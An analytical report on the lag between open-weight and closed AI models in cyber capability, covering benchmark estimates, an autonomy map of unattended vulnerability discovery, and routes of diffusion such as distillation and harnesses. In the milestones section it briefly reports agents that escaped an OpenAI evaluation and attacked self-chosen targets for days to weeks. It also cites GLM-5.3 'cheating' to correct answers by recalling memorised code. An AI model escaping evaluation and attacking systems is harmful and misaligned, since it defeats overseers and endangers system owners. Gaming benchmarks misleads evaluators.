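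Lbath and colleagues did not match individual models. They collected scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 and kept the 104 that were a new best among closed models or among open-weight models. They then fitted the same rate of progress to everything, with a separate starting level for each benchmark and a single delay for open-weight models. In simplified form, the fit is

score = starting level of benchmark + rate × (release date − delay)

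where the delay is zero for closed models. The best fit has a delay of 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0. Using a hundred scores makes the result less sensitive to any one model, but the fit assumes that the delay stayed the same for the whole period. It gives an average since 2024 and cannot show whether the lag has changed.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
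| AISI, internal tests | 2025 | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 | Time horizons on 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | almost 7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, simulated network | more than 7 |
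| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several benchmarks on one scale | 4 |
| UK AISI / CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, 41 exploit tasks and one network | none stated; roughly 3 to 5 from the network |
| CAISI, in Lbath and colleagues | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 against the US frontier | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, index of about fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | November 2026 | 104 best scores on twelve benchmarks | 7.6 (5.4 to 10.0) |

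### Why the estimates differ

CAISI and Epoch AI both tested GLM-5.3, but their estimates of its lag behind closed models differ by two or three months. One possible reason is the choice of reference model. Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, was much more capable than Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. If GLM-5.3 falls between them, the same performance gives a lag of just over six months when counted from Opus 4.6, the last closed model it beat, and just over four when counted from Mythos Preview, the first it failed to beat. The two organisations also use different benchmarks, which may explain the difference just as well.

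The lag also depends on whether a closed model counts from the day selected partners received it or the day anyone could sign up. Mythos Preview went only to partners. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is slightly below the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview but well above CAISI's figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were both public. GLM-5.3 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by about four months on this benchmark, though someone with access only to public models might have thought it was ahead of them. The partner date is the right one for measuring how long defenders with early access had to prepare.

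The open-weight side has a similar but smaller problem. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model so that it could finish safety evaluations and security hardening. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a post in which the company acknowledged that it could control who used the model before releasing the weights, but not afterwards. Measuring the lag to the release of the weights instead of the announcement adds half a month.

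Open-weight models lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones because small weaknesses compound. Suppose a closed model gets each step of an attack right 98% of the time, an open-weight model does so 95% of the time, and one failed step ends the run. The two are hard to tell apart on a single step, but over 32 steps the closed model succeeds in 52% of runs and the open-weight model in 19%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the effect is consistent with GLM-5.2 matching a February model on short tasks and only a November model on networks.

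GLM-5.3 also looks weaker on long attacks than on ExploitBench. Irregular ran it on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios, and it completed three (23%) at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of all its runs on the same benchmark, which is a stricter measure than counting a scenario as solved after one success. GLM-5.3 therefore probably had not caught up with Mythos Preview on long attacks, even if it had on browser exploits.

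A test set-up that does not bring out an open-weight model's full ability, known as poor elicitation, makes the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Companies that rent out open-weight models sometimes run degraded versions, which can also exaggerate the lag. CAISI avoided this for GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It also tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so refusals did little to lower their scores. This makes the comparison of ability fair, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on.

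Training aimed at well-known benchmarks, by contrast, makes the lag look too short. The clearest concern is CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to eWeek's report on Z.ai's announcement. Judged by CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 would have no lag, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

In its standard form, CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. This is closer to validation than to vulnerability discovery, although Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, presents CyberGym as a test of discovery. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes a similar objection and points out that the CyberGym paper reports 759 raw crashes for nine confirmed zero-days, or about 84 crashes for each. The three leading scores are also within one percentage point of each other, so CyberGym may no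 longer be hard enough to separate the best models.

None of this proves that Z.ai trained for the test. The model card describes the cyber ability as emergent. It attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It also reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, which would be surprising if the gains were confined to CyberGym.

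Remembering the original code can raise a model's test score. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, Help Net Security reports. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. In some runs, though, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory inflates scores for both open and closed models, and it distorts the measured lag only if one group relies on it more.

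Some evidence from outside cybersecurity suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering benchmark that CAISI had written itself. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, so they may understate the gap too, though it is uncertain how much of this effect carries over to cyber tasks. This is a reason to treat four months as the low end of the plausible range.

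### What a lag of six months means

The doubling time of the cyber time horizon converts a lag in months into a difference in ability:

ratio of horizons = 2^(lag / doubling time)

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and 4.7 months, give these ratios between the best closed model and the best open-weight model:

| Lag | Doubling time 8 months | Doubling time 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
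| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 months | 2.0 | 3.3 |

If open-weight models lag by six months and the best closed model can complete ten-hour tasks at a given success rate, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about six hours at the slower pace and just over four hours at the faster one. The closed model is clearly better, but an attacker with the open-weight model can still do most of the shorter work. These estimates follow an average trend, so they understate the gap just after a jump like that of April 2026.

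### Whether the lag is shrinking

The main evidence that the lag is shrinking is AISI's estimate, which fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But the two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models, one of which did worse on the simulated network than the range suggests. AISI has also published less detail about the 2025 tests than about the 2026 tests.

Other series show no decline. CAISI's estimate was about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months is more recent and sits at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the methods differ, so comparing the two directly is risky. On general ability, the gap grew slightly, though the change is so small that it could easily be noise. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average gap of 3 months, or around 7 points, in October 2025, compared with 4 months and 8 points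 in May 2026.

The gap in ability may not have shrunk, even if AISI is right that open-weight models now trail by fewer months. The middle of its range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, closed models' lead fell from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold. If the doubling time shortened from 8 months to 4.7, their lead grew slightly, from 2.0-fold to 2.3-fold. AISI's later estimate covers the period since late 2024, which favours the first case, in which the lead shrank.

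The narrowing is therefore plausible but not established. There is stronger evidence for a lag of roughly four to eight months in 2026, with short exploit tasks nearer four months and long attacks nearer eight.

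## When unattended discovery in real software reached partners, the public and open weights

Benchmark scores are evidence about how models handle prepared tasks. They leave open when anyone first used such models to find unknown flaws in software that people depend on. Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at NIST, dated this from published results on real software between January 2024 and 7 November 2026. (Their fit to twelve benchmarks is a separate part of the same paper.)

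### How the map rates a result

The result shows who could discover flaws, validate them, patch them and check the patches, and when. Each system receives an autonomy level for each of these four tasks, based on how much work remains for a person. The scale is adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Everything |
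| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Planning the task and specifying the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or helping when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses targets, works across many of them for long periods and recovers from its failures | Nothing |

At A2, for example, a researcher picks a function and has the model write a test input for it. At A4, the researcher only supplies the program, and the agent returns a list of flaws. Someone may check that list afterwards without lowering the level, because this check is how Lbath and colleagues measure correctness. They use four categories:

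- C0, below the bar: most results are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count.
- C1, capable: most results are right.
- C2, expert: results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published an expert rate.
- C3, expert in audited code: results are equally reliable on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

These categories are based on precision, the share of delivered results that the maintainers, the supplier or an independent reviewer accept as correct. Precision is the only rate that researchers can check, because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software. But an agent that reported a single flaw and was right would score 100%, so a high category shows that the reports are reliable but not that the search was thorough.

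Each result also has an access tier and an evidence grade. The tiers are the four described earlier, from developer only to open weights. The partner tier includes products that a company sells only through its sales team. Grade E1 is a developer's own report, E2 is a report with details that others can check, such as named targets or published advisories, and E3 is a result that an independent party confirmed. A report on hundreds of results can set a level alone, but a small sample needs other evidence to support it.

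### From 53,000 sources to 128 dated steps

The map covers 16 combinations of four tasks and four tiers. For each combination, it lists the dates when a system first reached a new level or category. Of these 128 steps, 85 come from direct evidence on real software and 35 from benchmarks. The other eight are inferences that a result achieved with one model carries over to a more widely available one.

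AI agents did most of the work. The search found 53,057 sources, from academic papers to maintainers' blog posts, and two agents marked 9,859 of them as relevant. A small local model ranked those from 2024 or later that concerned real software. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models then read the top 1,100 in full and had to support every rating with a quotation. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, so those were not invented, but they may still fail to support the ratings.

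Two separate runs scored each combination and agreed 83% of the time on whether a system had reached a level. One agent then argued for higher ratings, another argued for lower ones, and a third decided between them. A further round of reading added 55 steps and revised 18, mostly downwards.

Two authors checked the map in two stages. They first scored the 16 most recent entries themselves, and their autonomy levels matched the agents' in only 10 (63%). They then wrote down the rules behind their judgements, had the agents rescore everything, and reviewed every step against its sources. This time they agreed with the level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept (90%). The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because the agents were by then following the authors' own rules, and agreement was poor in the first check, the only blind comparison between people and agents.

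Anthropic also made Mythos Preview, one of the systems on the map, so Claude agents were rating another model from the same company. The authors' review limits any bias this could cause, but a second scoring with another company's models would have been a useful check.

### The milestones

In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps in processes that people had designed, such as writing inputs for a fuzzer. The main developments in discovery since then are as follows.

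| Date | System | Tier | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Big Sleep | Developer | An exploitable flaw in SQLite | A3, capable |
| May 2025 | RepoAudit | Public | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of reported bugs | A3, expert |
| June 2025 | XBOW | Partners | 72% of 886 closed reports were genuine | A4, capable |
| August 2025 | Agents for Android apps | Partners | 97% of reported zero-days held up | A4, expert |
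| April 2026 | Agent on Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | Chrome confirmed its findings | A4, capable |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Partners | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings were real | A4, expert in audited code |
| May 2026 | Aikido Attack | Public | A security firm confirmed 96% of findings | A4, expert |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in a published harness | Open weights | 94.5% of reports were true | A4, expert |

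XBOW's figure comes from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems. This milestone is the weakest of the group because XBOW published the number itself and its staff reviewed the reports first. The 72% includes the effect of their review, so the agent's own rate was probably lower. If XBOW is excluded, the first unattended system is the one for Android apps.

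The 90.6% figure for Mythos Preview has better support but covers less than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the scheme for selected partners, the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these serious findings. They accepted 1,587 (90.6%) as real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic did not describe the 1,752 as a random sample, and the rate does not cover findings that the model rated as less serious. Experts also cannot have examined all these projects as closely as they examined OpenBSD, so the label "audited code" fits some of the sample better than the rest.

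The security company VulnCheck later questioned Anthropic's updated rate of 91.4% because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is a fair reason to want more data, but it does not contradict the rate, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first.

The DeepSeek result comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi, 2026), which compared several models in an open-source harness. The harness first screens the code with fixed rules, and an agent then investigates each suspicious place. The model rechecks its own findings, and further stages trace each one to its cause, review the source code independently and try to trigger the flaw in isolation. High precision is therefore partly due to the harness's filtering. No single pairing of model and harness found every flaw the study found.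 The 94.5% also comes from one production codebase, so it is uncertain how well it would hold elsewhere.

In July 2026, the agents that escaped from an OpenAI evaluation became the first to reach A5. Hugging Face and METR confirmed that the agents chose their own targets and attacked them over days to weeks. Reports of similar incidents with models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers followed.

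### The measured lags

The map shows no delay between developers and partners, because XBOW's agent and the Android system both count for the partner tier from their first month. Unattended discovery took longer to reach the wider tiers. The table counts months from the first unattended system at any tier, with ranges in brackets.

| Precision of discovery | First system | To a public system | To an open-weight system |
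|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | June 2025 | 5.0 (2.8 to 9.9) | 9.9 (7.8 to 15.9) |
| Expert | August 2025 | 8.9 (0.2 to 9.7) | 13.7 (at least 5.0) |

The ranges show how the lags change if the earliest source at either end is excluded. They are wide because a single source often decides a date. Without the Android system, for example, the next unattended system with expert precision is Mythos Preview, whose figures Anthropic published on 22 May 2026. The test of Aikido Attack appeared only days later, so the lag to the public tier drops from 8.9 months to 0.2, and the lag to open weights drops to 5.0 months. Without the DeepSeek study, no open-weight system has reached expert precision, so the range for open weights has no upper end.

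The rule about supporting evidence matters just as much. In November 2025, researchers published an agent that searches firmware, the software built into devices. Lbath and colleagues count it as unattended for the public tier because other sources support it there, but one level lower for open weights because no other source does. If they had counted it as unattended at both tiers, the open-weight lag at capable precision would be about 5 months instead of 9.9.

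DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why Lbath and colleagues treat these lags as upper bounds. AISI had tested the model by July 2026, three months before the harness study appeared. If the model could have produced the same results then, the lag at expert precision was at most 11 months.

The first closed systems may also have been in use for a while before anyone wrote about them, but the error is probably larger for open weights. Companies that sell security tools have a strong reason to announce a first, while nobody has a similar reason to test each new open-weight model on real software.

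After a model's release, someone still has to build a harness, run it, wait for maintainers to respond and write up the results. That work may explain most of the difference between the measured lags for discovery and the four to eight months that benchmarks suggest. In *The 'Mythos Moment'*, a guide to the consequences for security policy, profserious expects frontier capabilities to reach open-weight models within 12 to 18 months. The longest measured lag for discovery is near the bottom of that range.

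Patching has spread less far than discovery. Closed systems could patch real software unattended by October 2025, but direct evidence shows open-weight models reaching only A2, where a person still specifies the steps. Lbath and colleagues infer from benchmarks that open-weight models reached A4 in August 2026. Nobody has shown this on real software, so an attacker using an open-weight model has better-tested tools than a maintainer using the same model.

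### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Some security researchers think these lags overstate the lead of the strongest models, because cheap models could already find the same flaws. Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, argued this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. He tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

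The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the network file system of FreeBSD, an operating system. One function copies login data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that the data fit into the 96 bytes still free. Fort gave eight models this function alone, told them that the data came from the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

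The other flaw, the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, depends on how two comparisons behave when very large numbers wrap around. Only one of the eight models produced a full explanation, even though the prompt included a hint about wraparound. Another model's answer described the code as robust.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort repeated the test three times per model, and three models called the repaired code vulnerable every time. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged both versions correctly in every run. This considerably weakens the original result, because a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored perfectly on the first test.

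Fort's experiment shows that small models can recognise and explain some serious flaws once directed to the right function. Fort acknowledges that it did not test whether they can search a codebase for those flaws. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 source files. If only one contained the flaw, a scanner that flagged it and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 1,750 false alarms alongside the one real finding.

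Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made this reply with an experiment. The company gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. It classed two of the models as open-source. None of the five reliably found either flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. On FreeBSD it named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different problem. When given only the relevant function, the models did much better, and all three closed ones recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time.

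Eight attempts, however, are too few to show that the models cannot find the flaws. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A model that finds a flaw once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of missing it eight times in a row, but would find it about ten times in a thousand runs. Semgrep's test therefore shows only that a plain request to examine a file is unreliable.

Results also depend on the harness. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 divided the OpenBSD file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs with this setup, after missing it in all of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it every time, and neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc still chose which files to search. Both models are closed, so the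 experiment is evidence more about public access than about open weights.

AISLE responded by searching a complete kernel. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every FreeBSD source file to GPT-5.4-nano, a very cheap closed model, and has the model recheck its own findings. Hundreds of findings survived the recheck. The company used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs, one of which the responsible maintainer confirmed. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

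This is much better evidence than the first test, since nobody told the scanner where to look. But most of the surviving findings went unchecked, so the scanner's precision is unknown. On Lbath and colleagues' scale, the scanner would count only if most of its reports were right.

An outside rerun suggests that they were not, at least with open-weight models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. With Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the final check, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Gemma did find that flaw in all 17 later runs on the relevant file alone, so its main weakness was false alarms. An extra stage then asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each fault. This cut the 30 findings to five and kept the FreeBSD flaw in all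 five trials in which clearbluejar supplied it.

All the companies in this dispute have something to sell. AISLE markets its scanner as about ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos, The Next Web reports, so it gains if customers believe that the system around the model matters most. Vidoc and Semgrep also sell code-scanning products, and Anthropic sells access to its models. Schneier, a security expert who reportedly advises AISLE, rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details behind its figures. Anthropic is waiting because publishing the details before users have installed the patches would put them at risk, but the delay also means that outsiders can check little of its evidence.

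Later comparisons have not settled the matter. AISLE credits itself and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. That is a respectable result for a small company, but the numbers are tiny and aren't adjusted for how much each side searched. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one type of web flaw, which lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Semgrep cautions that it scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once.

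Withholding Mythos Preview did not keep vulnerability discovery out of the public's hands, because open-weight models could find real flaws unattended by April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it. But seven months after partners received Mythos Preview, the map still had no public or open-weight system that could match it at finding flaws in long-audited code with few false alarms. This may partly be because nobody has paid security firms to check an open-weight model's findings on the same scale (six firms and 1,752 findings).

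## What makes the capability spread from one developer to the next

A cyber capability can reach a second developer in several ways, some of which don't involve the first developer's model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, even though Z.ai probably had little or no chance to copy Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's partners could use.

### Cyber skill from training on software work

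An AI agent fixing a bug in a large program has to read unfamiliar code, guess why something fails, run tests and keep track of the results, sometimes for hours. Finding a vulnerability takes much the same skills, so a developer that only wants to improve a model's programming may also improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for long-running tasks, according to the business news site KrASIA. CAISI found that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release.

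GLM-5.3 is more informative because Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in an environment, such as a sealed copy of a software project, and a program checks the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026), quotes Z.ai as crediting the improvement to more environments, more diverse tasks and more computing power. KrASIA reports that some of the tasks resemble several days of a senior engineer's work.

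These are Z.ai's own scores, from its model card *GLM-5.3*, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for comparison:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting a browser's JavaScript engine | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 |

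Z.ai says that cyber capability developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai mainly trained the model to find flaws and its skill at exploiting them grew as a side effect.

Kimi K3's results suggest that coding skill alone does not make a model good at exploiting vulnerabilities. By Z.ai's figures, it matches GLM-5.3 at software engineering but completed only about a third as many exploit tasks. Z.ai had more reason to tune the tests for its own model, but the British and American institutes also measured Kimi K3 at about 32% on ExploitBench. General progress in coding seems to give every serious developer some cyber ability, and training on security tasks probably explains much of the difference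 between them.

Post-training is also quick. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, without building a new base model. Other companies can continue training published weights in the same way. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

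Developers can also buy the training environments. Lambert has heard from many sources that American data companies sell to Chinese developers, who may be getting many of the environments that US developers use. Lambert is very unsure how large this trade is.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer questions or work through tasks, then trains a weaker model on the useful outputs. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The answer to one expensive query can be reused many times this way. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI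 and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

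The US government took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, Michigan Public reports. The memo was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions, according to The Next Web.

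On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers.

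China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. It said distillation is a normal technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

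The main disagreement is over how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The companies presumably found the tokens useful, since they collected billions of them, but it is unclear from the volume alone how much of a model's ability came from them. The advisory is also careless in places. It dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have contributed to R1, which came out in early 2025.

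The results for cyber skill in particular are hard to explain mainly by distillation. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is well above CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the two models that Z.ai allegedly distilled. A model that only imitated them should not have outscored both.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested GLM-5.1 on ten scenarios built from vulnerabilities that were not public. GLM-5.1 did better overall than Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled it from. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

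Lambert also doubts that distillation is the major factor, because a developer cannot distil training environments or the infrastructure to run them at scale. Reasoning copied from a stronger model could still give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Most plausibly, distillation saves developers who are behind time and money on general reasoning, and their own post-training adds most of the cyber skill.

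### Public harnesses

Software built by people other than a model's developer can also improve the model's cyber results. One example is IronCurtain, an open-source harness built by Niels Provos, who in 1998 committed the OpenBSD code with the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic later showcased. Provos explains in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026) that a coordinating agent reads a journal of everything tried so far and decides which specialist agent to send next. Each specialist starts with a clean memory and loads what it needs from files, so a long search does not overload the model. The agents read the code to form a hypothesis, then run a test to confirm or reject it.

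Provos used this harness with Opus 4.6 and found a new flaw in a widely used media framework. For a later search of a different library, Provos switched to the open-weight GLM-5.1 and changed nothing else. GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and built a test that confirmed it. Its runs averaged 27 million tokens, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. They still cost roughly as much as runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $30 per codebase, while runs with Opus cost $150.

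Provos slightly overstates the case in concluding that finding vulnerabilities is a problem of orchestration and does not need a frontier model. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow, and Provos used the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw GLM-5.1 found was. Outsiders could not check the findings because Provos withheld the names of the affected programs while their maintainers prepared fixes.

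Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a harness can add. Semgrep tested detection of a web flaw that lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. It scored the results using F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of flaws found. Given only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32%. Semgrep's own product, which has a purpose-built harness, scored 53% to 61%. The harness seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two models, though Semgrep sells the product and the comparison did not separate the harness's effect from that of the model inside it.

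A public harness also works with models that come out later. Anyone who has one can connect a new open-weight model to it on the day of release, which should shorten the time between a model's release and the first real vulnerabilities found with it.

### Cost and consumer hardware

An attacker with access to a model still has to pay to run it. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

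Cheap runs can make up for low reliability, but only if the model has some chance of success. One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model completes an attack 2% of the time, 71 attempts give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If it always gets stuck at the same step, more attempts won't help. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price partly reflects its weaker results on long attacks.

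The price per token for a given level of AI performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices help developers that are catching up, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt uses tokens.

Attackers may now be held back more by their limited skill with AI than by cost. In June 2026, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many AI-generated exploits seen in real attacks were not very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their ambitions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

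A model that runs on a home computer would remove even the need to rent a server. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card costing under $2,500. Epoch AI's list of research on open-weight models, which runs to 29 October 2026, has no newer estimate.

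That figure comes from general benchmarks, not cyber tests. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Cyber results from 2026 are mixed. Lebovic found that a small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some of the test's ten scenarios. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the test. But when clearbluejar tested AISLE's scanner with Gemma 4 31B, which is similar in size to the Qwen 3.6 model, almost all of its findings were false alarms.

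The strongest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Unattended vulnerability discovery will therefore probably take more than a year to reach home computers, although small models are clearly improving.

### What could widen the gap

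The leading closed developers' most obvious advantage is computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing costs have been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If further progress depends on ever more reinforcement learning, smaller companies may struggle to pay for it. But Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits even though US developers already had far more resources. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably uses its computing power more efficiently.

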